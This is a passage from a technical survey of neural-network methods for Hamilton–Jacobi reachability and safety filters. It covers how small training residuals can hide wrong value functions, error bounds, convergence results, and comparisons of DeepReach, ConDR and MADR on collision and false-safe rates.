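3. It keeps the cells whose values fell and adds their neighbours, whose slopes may have changed as a result. Cells that are no longer near the boundary drop out.
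4. It repeats the last two steps until no active cells are left.

In the example, the boundary moves outwards from 6.25 m, cell by cell, until full braking is enough to keep the value from falling. Tonkens and colleagues prove that if the process converges, it ends with the largest subset of the original safe set in which the system can stay forever. A full-grid computation from the same starting function would find the same set. Because the repair never raises values, it removes false-safe states but cannot recover safe states that the network had marked unsafe.

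They then used the functions in safety filters, with nominal controllers that would cause failures on their own. The table gives the results for the two quadrotors with a standard linear controller.

| Starting function | Updates, compared with full grid | Failures before | After patching | After full-grid update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (2 variables), distance to obstacle | 2.0% | 14% | 0% | – |
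| Cruise control (2), correct function with added errors | 0.9% | 51% | 0% | – |
| Vertical quadrotor (4), learned | 7.7% | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Planar quadrotor (6), learned | 1.0% | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

The proof covers only the discretised system, and Tonkens and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to coarse grids. In six dimensions, the full-grid solution did much worse than the patched one, so the full grid was too coarse to serve as a reference.

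The grid also limits how far the method scales. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space, so working only in a thin layer around it divides the number of cells by roughly the number of points per axis. With 101 points per axis, the layer still has on the order of 10¹⁰ cells for six variables and 10²⁴ for thirteen. Tonkens and colleagues estimate that patching extends grid methods by one or two dimensions, which is far from enough for the 13-variable quadrotor.

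## When a small residual means a correct value function

A trained DeepReach network has a small average residual, so it nearly satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality at most of the sampled points. But a safety filter relies on the network's values, which can be badly wrong even when the average residual is tiny.

### Zigzags with almost no residual

Suppose a point can move either way along a line at 1 m/s. The least time it needs to leave the interval from −1 to 1 is its distance to the nearer end, u(x) = 1 − |x|. This function is the viscosity solution of |u′| = 1 with u = 0 at both ends. The zigzags with slopes of 1 and −1 from the first section also satisfy this equation except at their kinks. One of them is the valley |x| − 1, which gives −1 at the centre instead of 1.

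A sine network has no kinks, but it can come very close to the valley. For example, a parabola can replace the tip between −w and w:

u(x) = x²/(2w) + w/2 − 1 for |x| ≤ w.

The residual |u′| − 1 is zero outside this stretch and |x|/w − 1 inside it, so its mean square over the whole interval is w/3. With w = 0.003, the mean squared residual is 0.001, but the value at the centre is wrong by almost 2. Making w smaller reduces the loss but not the error. If w is small enough, random samples are unlikely to reveal the problem. At w = 10⁻⁶, a batch of 65,000 uniform points misses the rounded tip 94% of the time.

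Unlike the average, the largest residual cannot be small for any continuously differentiable function that is zero at both ends. By Rolle's theorem, such a function has a point in between where u′ = 0, and the residual there is |0 − 1| = 1. Requiring a small largest residual therefore rules out the smoothed valley, but it also rules out the smoothed peak, which is within w/2 of the true solution. If their tips are rounded over the same width, the two functions have the same residual at every point, because u and −u have the same |u′|. Neither the average loss, which is small for both, nor the largest residual can therefore be used to distinguish them.

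### A wrong solution when the true one is smooth

The kink in the true solution is not the only source of trouble. Suppose a boat drifts towards a dam at 1 m/s and can only move sideways, at up to 1 m/s. Let x be its sideways position and y its distance from the dam, so ẋ = u, ẏ = −1 and l = y. Steering makes no difference, and the true value is V = y − τ, which has no kinks at all. Now consider

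Ṽ = y − τ + max{0, τ − |x|}.

This function equals l at τ = 0, never exceeds l, and satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality wherever it has a gradient. For |x| < τ, its slope along τ is 0, and H = |∂Ṽ/∂x| − ∂Ṽ/∂y = 1 − 1 = 0. But with one second to go, it labels half of the area with |x| < 1 and 0 < y ≤ 1 as safe, although every boat there reaches the dam.

Rounding off the kinks of Ṽ over a width w gives a continuously differentiable function with nearly the same values and a mean squared residual of at most w/3 for |x| ≤ 1. Building the terminal condition or V ≤ l into the network does not rule out this smoothed function, because it satisfies both. Its largest residual is 1 however small w is, because at the top of the ridge the slope along x is zero and H = −1.

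These examples show that a value function with a small average loss can be wrong, but not that training usually produces one. DeepReach trained on an average loss for Air3D, and its tube was still almost correct.

### From the largest residual to the largest value error

A bound on the residual at every state and time does give a bound on the value error. The derivation is simplest with the form of the equation that Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use:

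∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, with V = l at τ = 0.

The minimum with zero replaces the condition V ≤ l, because it lets the value fall but never rise as the horizon grows. The true value function is the viscosity solution of both forms. Suppose a continuously differentiable V_θ satisfies, everywhere,

|V_θ(x, 0) − l(x)| ≤ ρ₁ and |∂V_θ/∂τ − min{0, H}| ≤ ρ₂.

Let W = V_θ − ρ₁ − ρ₂τ. The subtracted terms do not depend on x, so W has the same H as V_θ, and ∂W/∂τ is smaller than ∂V_θ/∂τ by ρ₂. Therefore ∂W/∂τ ≤ min{0, H} everywhere, and W ≤ l at τ = 0. Since W does not increase with τ, W ≤ l at every horizon, so W is a subsolution.

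A subsolution never exceeds the true value. To see why, let the controller always choose the action that attains the maximum in H for W. As time passes and the time to go shrinks, W changes along the trajectory at the rate ∇W · f − ∂W/∂τ. This rate is at least H − ∂W/∂τ, whatever the disturbance does, and so it is never negative. W therefore never falls along the way, and l is always at least as large as W. The smallest l on the trajectory is then at least the starting value of W, which means that V ≥ W. (The comparison principle for viscosity solutions makes this argument rigorous and extends it to functions with kinks.)

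The same argument with the signs reversed shows that V_θ + ρ₁ + ρ₂τ is never below V. Together, the two halves give the comparison bound:

|V_θ(x, τ) − V(x, τ)| ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂τ.

If a network for the braking car has exact terminal values and a residual of at most 0.5 m/s, its values are within 1 m of the true values for a two-second horizon and within 5 m for a ten-second horizon. The bound cannot be improved in general, because the smoothed boat function has ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 1, and its error in midstream is almost exactly τ.

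DeepReach's residual, max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − l}, gives a slightly weaker bound. A residual of at most ρ₂ still allows V_θ to rise ρ₂ above l almost immediately after τ = 0, so the error is guaranteed to be at most max{ρ₁, ρ₂} + ρ₂τ.

For safety, only the upper half of the bound matters. If V_θ(x, 0) ≤ l + ρ₁ and ∂V_θ/∂τ − min{0, H} ≤ ρ₂ everywhere, then V_θ ≤ V + ρ₁ + ρ₂τ. Every unsafe state then has a learned value of at most ρ₁ + ρ₂τ, so setting the correction level δ to this number removes all false-safe states. *ConDR* proves a version of this for networks built to match the terminal values exactly and satisfy V_θ ≤ l, in which r ≤ ρ everywhere implies V_θ ≤ V + ρτ. A very negative residual only makes the network too cautious, so ConDR trains the residual towards a margin below zero, as the next section describes.

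The one-sided condition also tolerates some kinks. In the interval example it becomes |u′| ≤ 1, which the smoothed peak satisfies everywhere. A valley in the true value function is harder. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a long pillar of half-width c and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. With l = max{|x| − c, y}, where y is the distance to the pillar's front, the value in front of the pillar for a long enough horizon is

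V = (|x| + y − c)/2.

V has a valley at x = 0, where passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good. A smooth approximation rounds the bottom of the valley. Its slope along x is zero there, so H = −0.5 and the residual is about 0.5, however narrow the rounding. For a network that follows V closely, the best guaranteed error bound is therefore about 2 m at four seconds, even if the actual error is a millimetre. Robots can often pass an obstacle on either side, so this seriously limits the bound's usefulness for smooth networks.

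Training does not establish the premise of the bound, because the average residual can be low even when the residual is high in a small region. Solanki and colleagues therefore add the largest error in each batch to the average, with a weight of 10% during the time curriculum and 30% during fine-tuning. But this covers only the sampled points, and ConDR notes that finitely many samples can give only a probabilistic estimate of the true maximum. Proving a bound for the whole region requires a solver of the kind described in a later section.

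### A convergence theorem for DeepReach

William Hofgard's *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* proves that DeepReach converges if its loss, measured by the largest error, goes to zero. The loss in the theorem is

L(θ) = sup |V_θ(x, 0) − l(x)| + λ · sup |max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H, V_θ − l}|,

where "sup" means the largest value over all states in a region K and, in the second term, all times up to the horizon. The original DeepReach uses averages in both places. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

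- The controls and disturbances come from closed and bounded sets.
- K is closed and bounded, and trajectories under optimal play that start in K stay there until the horizon ends.
- The speed f is bounded on K.
- The equation has a classical solution, which has a gradient everywhere, and this gradient is Lipschitz. It is also the only viscosity solution.

Under these assumptions, networks with a smooth, bounded and non-constant activation can make L as small as desired, because they can uniformly approximate V and all its slopes. By the main theorem, if L goes to zero along any sequence of networks, their values converge uniformly to V on K over the whole horizon.

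The proof treats each network as the exact solution of a slightly different equation, with the network's residual on the right-hand side. As L goes to zero, these equations converge uniformly to the true one. At each point, Hofgard takes the highest and lowest limits of the networks' values as L goes to zero and the inputs approach that point. The highest limits form a subsolution of the true equation, and the lowest form a supersolution. By the comparison principle, the subsolution cannot exceed the supersolution. The highest limit also cannot be below the lowest, so the two are equal and form a solution of the true equation, whose only solution is V.

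The theorem holds whichever optimiser produced the networks, but it does not establish whether any optimiser will bring L close to zero, or how quickly. It also assumes that the largest residual can be measured to any accuracy, while in practice the program estimates it from samples. Hofgard leaves a convergence rate in terms of the loss to future work. The comparison bound gives one, since it makes the value error at most proportional to the two largest errors in L, but how fast training reduces those errors remains open.

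The interval example fails the smoothness assumption because 1 − |x| has a kink. By Rolle's theorem, the largest residual of a smooth network is never below 1, so no sequence of such networks can bring the corresponding loss to zero. The theorem would remain true without the smoothness assumption, but its hypothesis would never be met here. The boat's value function is smooth, and the chosen norm distinguishes it from the wrong function, since the true function has zero loss and the wrong one has a loss of at least λ.

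Real problems often don't meet these conditions. In Air3D, the target function l is the distance between the two vehicles minus a constant, so it has no gradient where the vehicles coincide. V equals l at τ = 0, so V has no gradient there either, although Hofgard treats Air3D as a case where smoothness is not a concern. Hofgard also argues that rescaling the states to lie between −1 and 1 always provides a suitable K, but rescaling only changes the units. A boat at the edge of the training box still drifts out of it, and its value then depends on states where nobody has checked the residual.

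Hofgard tested the loss by further training the published Air3D network mentioned earlier. After 1,000 epochs, about five minutes on one GPU, the network's tube was visibly closer to the true one for vehicles facing each other, where the original had been worst. Over 10,000 epochs, training became slightly less stable, but the largest error kept falling. Hofgard compared the result with the starting network, not with one given the same extra training on the average loss, so the test does not isolate the effect of the norm.

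### How much an average can hide

An Lᵖ loss averages the p-th power of the residual's size, so a higher p gives more weight to large residuals, from the plain average at p = 1 to only the largest residual at L^∞. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied which p is enough for a small loss to mean an accurate solution for a class of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations. These equations are the counterpart of the reachability equation for a single controller minimising a cost, here with random noise in the dynamics.

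They call an equation stable for a given loss if the error of the solution shrinks at least in proportion to the residual as the residual goes to zero. For their class of equations, with some restrictions on the cost, the Lᵖ loss gives stability when p grows in proportion to the number of variables n. They also construct an equation for which, at any p up to n/4, some smooth function has exact terminal values and an arbitrarily small Lᵖ residual but an arbitrarily large error. The usual mean squared loss corresponds to p = 2, so it fails for this equation whenever n is at least 8.

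Neither result applies directly to reachability. The equations of Wang and colleagues contain the slopes raised to powers greater than one, while H in a reachability problem grows only in proportion to the slopes. Their equations also include noise, which smooths the solutions. The boat example has no noise and only two state variables, yet a small average residual does not guarantee a correct value function there for any finite p.

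During training, Wang and colleagues approximate the largest residual with a search. Each training step draws random points, moves them 20 times in the direction that increases the squared residual, and trains on the resulting points. The table shows the relative error on a control problem with 100 variables and a known solution.

| Loss | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Mean square at random points | 3.47% |
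| L⁴ | 2.42% |
| L⁸ | 53.55% |
| L¹⁶ | 113.24% |
| Mean square at points found by the search | 0.27% |

The theory favours a high p, but raising p directly made the loss too hard to minimise. With 250 variables, the search reduced the error from 6.74% to 0.95%, and the error that also counts slopes from 17.5% to 4.4%. All methods ran for the same number of training steps, but the search used far more computation per step, which may explain part of its advantage. Park and Tu's race car results also showed that concentrating on large residuals does not always help.

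A small average residual is enough if the residual cannot change too abruptly. Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods*, makes this precise for control problems with a fixed final time and no disturbance. If the residual reaches M somewhere and its Lipschitz constant is K_r, it is still at least M/2 within a distance of M/(2K_r). A high peak therefore has a minimum width and adds a minimum amount to the average. This argument does not rule out the smoothed valley, because its residual has a Lipschitz constant of 1/w, which grows as fast as the loss shrinks.

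With d state variables plus time, the resulting bound on the largest residual is proportional to the mean squared loss to the power 1/(d + 3), once the loss is small. Halving the bound requires a loss 64 times smaller with three state variables and 65,536 times smaller with 13. Nakano combines this bound with a comparison bound like the one above and adds a term for trajectories that leave the sampled region. The combined bound holds for the viscosity solution even where that solution has kinks, but only if the network's higher derivatives stay within a limit.

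In Nakano's test with one state variable and a horizon of 1, the best networks had errors well below the guaranteed bound. One had a largest residual of 0.031 and a terminal error of 0.005 on the test grids, which would allow a value error of about 0.036 even without the extra term, but the largest actual error was 0.0125. The test illustrates the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because Nakano did not enforce the limit on derivatives in training and used the known solution to select the best network from each run.

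### Losses built on finite differences

Another remedy is to change the residual itself so that the wrong zigzags no longer have a small one. Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Massucco (2024), in *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks*, replace the slope at a point with differences to its neighbours at a distance h:

p⁺ = [u(x + h) − u(x)]/h and p⁻ = [u(x) − u(x − h)]/h.

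For the interval example, written as (u′)² = 1, their residual is

((p⁺ + p⁻)/2)² − 1 − α(p⁺ − p⁻)/2.

This is the standard, monotone Lax–Friedrichs scheme. The last term acts like a small viscosity of strength αh/2 and has opposite signs at peaks and valleys. With α = 2.5 and h = 0.1, the mean squared residual is about 0.05 for the peak 1 − |x| and 0.47 for the valley |x| − 1. Rounding the valley's tip over a distance much shorter than h hardly changes its residual, because the finite differences reach across the tip. A random sample is also reasonably likely to detect the kink, because the kink affects every point within h of it.

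Gradient descent can also stop at a critical point, where no small change to the function reduces the loss to first order. For the ordinary squared residual, the constant function u = 0 is such a point, even though its residual is −1 everywhere. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that any critical point of the finite-difference loss whose slopes are at most K_u has zero residual if α exceeds the largest rate at which H can change with the slopes in that range. In the interval example, this means α > 2K_u. The condition does not depend on h, so h can go to zero with α fixed. Under the usual conditions for monotone schemes, the solutions then converge to the viscosity solution.

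In a reachability problem, the derivative of H with respect to the slopes is f, so α must exceed the fastest rate of change of any state variable. A fast system therefore needs a smaller h to keep the artificial viscosity low. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues start training with a large h and reduce it in stages. Each training point requires evaluating the network there and at 2d neighbours, which is 27 evaluations for the 13-variable quadrotor.

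*Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai, 2026) extends the result to general monotone schemes and time-dependent equations. When the unknowns are the values at the grid points, the solution of the scheme is the only critical point of the loss. The paper also proves a discrete comparison bound: the largest error after n time steps is at most the initial or boundary error plus the sum of the largest residuals at each step, each multiplied by the step length. This is again the bound ρ₁ + ρ₂τ, but the scheme's solution doesn't need a gradient, so kinks don't prevent a small residual. The remaining error is the difference between the scheme's solution and the viscosity solution.

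The loss is still an average, and the corresponding bound for mean squared errors is much weaker. It multiplies the error by a factor greater than one at every time step. With one state variable, a grid spacing of 0.1, a horizon of 1 and a scheme with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product of these factors is more than 20,000, however short the time steps are.

Finer grids also slow down the minimisation, so Bokanowski and colleagues train on coarse grids first and then refine them. Their examples have up to eight dimensions. The guarantee about critical points applies to the grid values, not to a network's weights, so gradient descent on the weights can still get stuck. Contract2Reach's convergence theorem does not cover the trained networks either.

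## How unsafe states get labelled safe, and losses that make it rarer

A learned value function can cause a crash in two ways. One is a value error that makes an unsafe state false-safe. Suppose the braking car is 9.7 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The true value is −0.3, so even full braking cannot stop the car in time. If the network's value is 0.5 m too high, the network returns 0.2, and the safety filter does not override the cruise control.

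Now suppose the car is 12 m away and the network returns the correct value of 2. The car can still stop, but the braking command depends on the slope of V along speed, which should be −2. If the learned slope is positive, the controller releases the brake, or accelerates if it can, and the car hits a wall it could have avoided. This is a policy error, and it can happen even when the values are nearly right. A ripple in the learned value with an amplitude of 5 cm that repeats every 0.1 m/s has slopes of up to 3, enough to reverse the sign. Once the car reaches a speed where the sign is wrong, it stops braking and hits the wall at that speed. Feng, Sahin and colleagues saw severe ripples of this kind when DeepReach-MPC's sine network had to learn the kinked safety boundary of their quadrotor and gate problem.

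A network's controller can crash often even when the network rarely labels unsafe states safe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, trained DeepReach on a ten-variable quadrotor in a large room with dozens of spherical obstacles. For 99.3% of the states that the network labelled safe, at least one of about a thousand simulated control sequences avoided every obstacle. Yet the network's controller crashed when started from 13% of them. This is an extreme case, because the training budget was meant for a much smaller room. Jang and Xiao also tested a three-variable car in eight scenes where a grid solution was available. The longest-trained DeepReach networks had no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance, but they still crashed in up to 0.7% of rollouts.

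A rollout under the induced policy can reveal both kinds of error, but a crash does not show which kind caused it. Telling them apart requires a reference solution or a better controller that survives from the same state.

### Where value errors come from

DeepReach's loss gives residuals of 0.1 and −0.1 the same weight, so it does not steer training toward the error that is harmless for safety. A positive residual r = ∂V/∂τ − H can lift the learned value above the true one, while a negative residual is harmless because it pushes the learned value down.

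Without a disturbance, the equation can rule out underestimates of the value but still admit overestimates, which are the dangerous error. Jang and Xiao prove that if a Lipschitz function V_θ equals l at τ = 0 and max{r, V_θ − l} is exactly zero everywhere except at kinks, V_θ is never below the true value. For example, the wrong solution for the boat drifting towards a dam added a ridge to the true value y − τ. Subtracting the same ridge gives a trench, where r = −2, so the equation rules it out. H is calculated for the best steering, so a false sideways slope makes steering seem useful and raises H, while no slope can make steering seem harmful. With a disturbance, false slopes can also lower H, so the result does not extend to games such as Air3D.

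Smooth networks also round off kinks in the value function, which causes errors. In the example of the robot driving towards a pillar, rounding the valley of V = (|x| + y − c)/2 over 20 cm on each side raises its floor by 5 cm. The predicted unsafe region directly in front of the pillar then ends 10 cm too early, so the network labels some unsafe states safe. Rounding a peak lowers the value, which only makes the network label some safe states unsafe.

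Errors at short horizons spread to longer ones. After one second of full braking, the car that started 9.7 m from the wall is 2.2 m away and moving at 5 m/s, and its true value is still −0.3. If the network has already learned 0.2 for that state, it will tend to learn 0.2 for the starting state too, and for every other state whose best trajectory passes through it. Teoh and colleagues found that compounding errors weaken the learned pursuer in particular when the horizon is long.

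Finally, the average loss can hide large errors in small regions. Suppose V_θ is differentiable, never exceeds l, and is too high by b at some state. Jang and Xiao show that the positive part of r must then add up to at least b along the trajectory of the induced policy. If the network returns 1 instead of −1 for the car at 9 m, with a two-second horizon, the positive part of r must average at least 1 m/s along that trajectory. This residual is large, but one trajectory fills almost none of the state space. A squared two-sided loss registers the error but gives it no more weight than harmless residuals elsewhere. Jang and Xiao write that this loss misses the error because positive and negative residuals cancel, but squared residuals cannot cancel.

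Jang and Xiao's network takes the obstacles as an input, and they expect false-safe errors to concentrate in rarely sampled cases, such as dense clusters of obstacles. Searching for violations and replaying the worst ones in training cut the share of test points with a violation from 0.22% to 0.08%. Adding more random points instead cut it only to 0.16%.

### Scores that hide false-safe states

The usual overlap score divides the intersection of the learned and true sets by their union, so it penalizes labelling an unsafe state safe about as much as labelling a safe state unsafe. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test states are unsafe. One network labels 50 of them safe and gets everything else right. Another identifies all 1,000 but also labels 53 safe states unsafe. Both have an overlap of about 0.95 for the unsafe set, but only the first lets the system enter unsafe states.

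Measuring overlap on the safe set obscures unsafe states labelled safe even more. In Teoh and colleagues' vehicle pursuit game, where 7.5% of the region was unsafe, a network that labelled every state safe would have scored 0.925, almost as high as ISAACS (0.928).

False-safe rates are more informative, but their denominators differ. *ConDR* divides by the number of unsafe states, which gives 5% for the 50 false-safe states in the example. *Contract2Reach* divides by the number of states labelled safe, which gives 0.55%. Feng, Sahin and colleagues divide by the number of starting states from which the learned controller failed. In their narrow passage problem, the controller failed from 286 of 100,000 typical starts (0.29%), and the reported rate was 100% because the network had labelled all the starts safe. They chose these starts to be safe by construction, so they attribute the failures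 to the policy and not to an overoptimistic value function.

### A training target below the true value

DeepReach-MPC, the gradient-free solver and Contract2Reach already lean towards caution, but they depend on rollouts to expose the errors. ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, changes the equation error itself, so that training aims for a subsolution. It writes the value function as

V_θ(x, τ) = l(x) − τ · softplus(N_θ(x, τ)),

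where N_θ is the network's output and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. V_θ therefore equals l at τ = 0 and stays below it at every longer horizon, whatever the weights are. Of the conditions for a subsolution, only r ≤ 0 still depends on training.

Training never reaches its target exactly, so ConDR aims for r ≤ −m, with a small margin m. A residual that misses this target by less than m is still negative and does no harm. The loss is the average of

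max{0, r + m} + 1.2 · min{|r + m|, l − V_θ} + 0.15 · max{0, −(r + m)}.

The term max{0, r + m} penalises residuals above −m. Used alone, it can be minimised by a useless function. For the car, V_θ = p − Cτ has r = v − C, so the penalty is zero everywhere if C exceeds the top speed by at least m. But this function labels every car within Cτ metres of the wall unsafe, even one that is standing still.

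The min term excludes such functions because it is small only where r is close to −m or V_θ is close to l. This matches the original equation, which requires one of its two parts to be zero at every point. The last term penalises residuals below −m to help the optimisation. Its weight is small because the term is not zero even for the correct value function. For example, when a car is backing away from the wall, V = l is correct and r is far below −m.

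The complete loss is less one-sided than this description suggests. Where V_θ is well below l, a residual 0.1 above −m gives a loss of 0.22, and one 0.1 below −m gives a loss of 0.135. Much of the caution must therefore come from the margin.

### What the margin guarantees

ConDR trains towards the exact solution V_m of a shifted problem,

max{r + m, V_m − l} = 0, with V_m = l at τ = 0.

*ConDR* proves that V − mτ ≤ V_m ≤ V. The upper bound holds because r ≤ −m makes V_m a subsolution of the original problem. For the lower bound, subtracting mτ from V leaves the slopes along the state variables unchanged, so H stays the same and r falls by m. This makes V − mτ a subsolution of the shifted problem, so it cannot exceed that problem's solution, V_m. With m = 0.02 m/s and a two-second horizon, the braking car's boundary at 10 m/s moves from 10 m to at most 10.04 m.

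This theorem covers the exact solution of the shifted problem, not the trained network. A trained network has positive residuals in some places, and the theorem does not limit their number or size. Only the comparison bound applies to the network, and it requires a bound on r at every state and time.

The margin also partly protects against model errors. If r ≤ −m everywhere for the modelled system, and the true system's H differs by at most m, then r ≤ 0 for the true system too. The size of the model error that a given margin covers depends on the slopes of V. At 10 m/s, losing 2% of the car's 5 m/s² of braking, or 0.1 m/s², changes H by 0.2 m/s. A margin of 0.02 therefore covers a loss of only 0.01 m/s². Covering the full 2% requires m = 0.2, which can move the boundary by up to 0.4 m over two seconds.

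### Comparison with DeepReach and MADR

*ConDR* compares its method with DeepReach, MADR and a combination that adds MADR's simulated labels to ConDR's loss. DeepReach and MADR both use the exact terminal condition. The test systems are Air3D, its six-variable version (Air6D), a nine-variable system of three cooperating vehicles, and the 13-variable quadrotor, all with a one-second horizon. The margin is 0.085 for the quadrotor and 0.02 for the others. Results are averages over five training runs for Air3D and three for the other systems.

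The two pursuit games have a reference solution. In the table below, the overlap refers to the unsafe sets, and the last column gives the share of states where the learned value does not exceed the true one.

| System | Method | Overlap | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | V_θ ≤ V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 0.59% | 66% |
| | ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 0.71% | 96% |
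| | MADR | 0.952 | 2.66% | 0.21% | 44% |
| | ConDR + MADR | 0.963 | 1.72% | 0.20% | 74% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 0.950 | 1.23% | 0.32% | 47% |
| | ConDR | 0.924 | 0.06% | 0.65% | 99% |
| | MADR | 0.933 | 1.96% | 0.40% | 53% |
| | ConDR + MADR | 0.936 | 0.23% | 0.52% | 93% |

ConDR has the lowest overlap on both systems and the fewest false-safe states. On Air3D, MADR has a higher overlap than DeepReach, but its false-safe rate is twelve times as high. ConDR's results vary between runs. Four of its five Air3D runs had no false-safe states, so the fifth must have labelled about 0.45% of the unsafe states safe, twice DeepReach's average.

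The nine- and 13-variable systems have no reference solution, so *ConDR* estimates a residual bound from samples. For each network, it draws 200,000 random states and times and measures how far r or V_θ − l exceeds zero. It then sorts these violations and takes the one at rank 198,137 as ρ. With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of the sampled region has a violation greater than ρ. The comparison bound then suggests raising the threshold for "safe" from zero to ρT, where T is the horizon. For DeepReach and MADR, which can also violate V ≤ l, the new threshold is ρ(T + 1).

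| System | Measure | DeepReach | ConDR | MADR | ConDR + MADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | Points with a violation | 25% | 1% | 49% | 11% |
| | ρ | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.056 | 0.096 |
| | Unsafe volume after the shift | 11.6% | 9.7% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| Air6D | Points with a violation | 52% | 3% | 50% | 11% |
| | ρ | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.158 | 0.144 |
| | Unsafe volume after the shift | 12.9% | 9.4% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
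| Three vehicles | Points with a violation | 49% | 3% | 48% | 7% |
| | ρ | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.128 | 0.109 |
| | Unsafe volume after the shift | 37.9% | 24.7% | 49.1% | 31.4% |
| Quadrotor | Points with a violation | 49% | 3% | 48% | 9% |
| | ρ | 0.231 | 0.158 | 0.327 | 0.316 |
| | Unsafe volume after the shift | 12.4% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 9.7% |

ConDR's violations are rarer and smaller, and its shifted unsafe sets are the smallest. Part of this size advantage comes from the formula, which with T = 1 shifts DeepReach and MADR by 2ρ but ConDR by only ρ. The shifted sets are not guaranteed to contain every unsafe state, because the comparison bound requires r ≤ ρ everywhere and the sampling leaves up to 1% of the region unchecked.

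### Collisions with the filter switched on

*ConDR* also uses each network as a safety filter. A nominal controller flies straight, or keeps its initial velocity for the quadrotor, until V_θ ≤ 0, when the network's policy takes over. In the pursuit games, the opponent either turns towards the evader as hard as it can or follows the worst-case policy of a separate DeepReach network. Each run has 400 starting states. Some tests start from states that the reference solution shows to be safe, and the others only from states some distance from failure. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that end in a collision.

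| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR | MADR | ConDR + MADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 17.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 21.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 15.3 |
| Air6D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 14.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 16.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| Air3D, unchecked starts | 26.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
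| Air6D, unchecked starts | 18.2 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Three vehicles, unchecked starts | 15.5 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Quadrotor, unchecked starts | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

ConDR has the fewest collisions in every test, and except on the quadrotor it overrides the nominal controller about as often as the other methods do. But on Air6D the system still crashes from 2.1% and 7.8% of states known to be safe. ConDR labels only 0.06% of the unsafe states there as safe, so value errors probably explain few of these crashes. More likely causes are policy errors, or the system crossing the boundary between two decisions of the filter. A loss that lowers the learned values does not directly address either problem.

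On the quadrotor, ConDR's collision rate of 5.2% is still more than half the rate without any filter. ConDR also intervenes in 1.4% of the time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. Some of the starting states may be unsafe for any controller, so it is unclear how many of these collisions were avoidable.

The baselines may also have been undertrained. All methods trained on Air6D for 15,000 epochs, and MADR's planner labelled 500 states per refinement stage. Teoh and colleagues used 150,000 epochs and a set of 20,000 states for their own six-variable pursuit game. The comparison is fair in that every method trained for the same number of epochs, but ConDR's lead might shrink with longer training.

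To test the protection against model errors, *ConDR* made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, without updating the filter's model. In these games, this changes H by up to 1.5M, so the theorem covers M up to about two thirds of m. In the tests, collision rates stayed level until M roughly equalled m, then rose. As M grew, a network trained with m = 0 failed almost as early as DeepReach. However, overlap fell steadily as m increased from 0 to 0.1.

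### Which parts of the loss matter

*ConDR* also trained versions of the method on Air3D with some parts left out. Collisions are for safe starts and the simple pursuer.

| Version | Overlap | Unsafe states labelled safe | Points with a violation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 25.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepReach with V_θ ≤ l built in | 0.963 | 0.14% | 23.4% | 1.9% |
| Built-in V_θ ≤ l, only max{0, r + m}, m = 0 | 0.086 | 0% | 0% | 34.8% |
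| ConDR with m = 0 | 0.962 | 0.21% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| ConDR without the min term | 0.707 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ConDR without the last term | 0.898 | 0.14% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ConDR without built-in V_θ ≤ l | 0.924 | 1.07% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Building the constraint V_θ ≤ l into DeepReach more than halves its collisions and improves the overlap. Without this constraint, ConDR's loss does worse than plain DeepReach. The margin m accounts for nearly all of the reduction in violations, as expected from the loss weights. With m = 0, ConDR violates the inequalities about as often as DeepReach.

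The version trained with only the loss max{0, r + m} labels every state unsafe, so it has no false-safe states. It still crashes in 34.8% of rollouts, about twice as often as with no filter. These crashes are entirely policy errors, because the filter is always active and the learned gradient steers the aircraft badly.

The benefit of building in V_θ ≤ l may not carry over to other training methods. Park and Tu tested the same softplus form with plain equation training and swish networks, and it raised the relative error from 0.65 to 0.75 on the vertical drone and from 0.09 to 0.16 in a pursuit game. When they sampled training points along trajectories instead, the form made little difference.

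Jang and Xiao use a different loss to keep the network from labelling every state unsafe. It rewards high values and penalises violations of the inequality. They use the ordinary two-sided loss for the first half of training, then switch to this one. In five groups of test scenes, a network trained only with the two-sided loss labelled 0.7% of safe states unsafe, but it also labelled some unsafe states safe and had a collision rate of up to 0.14%. With the switch, the network labelled 0.9% of safe states unsafe, but it labelled no unsafe states safe and had no collisions.

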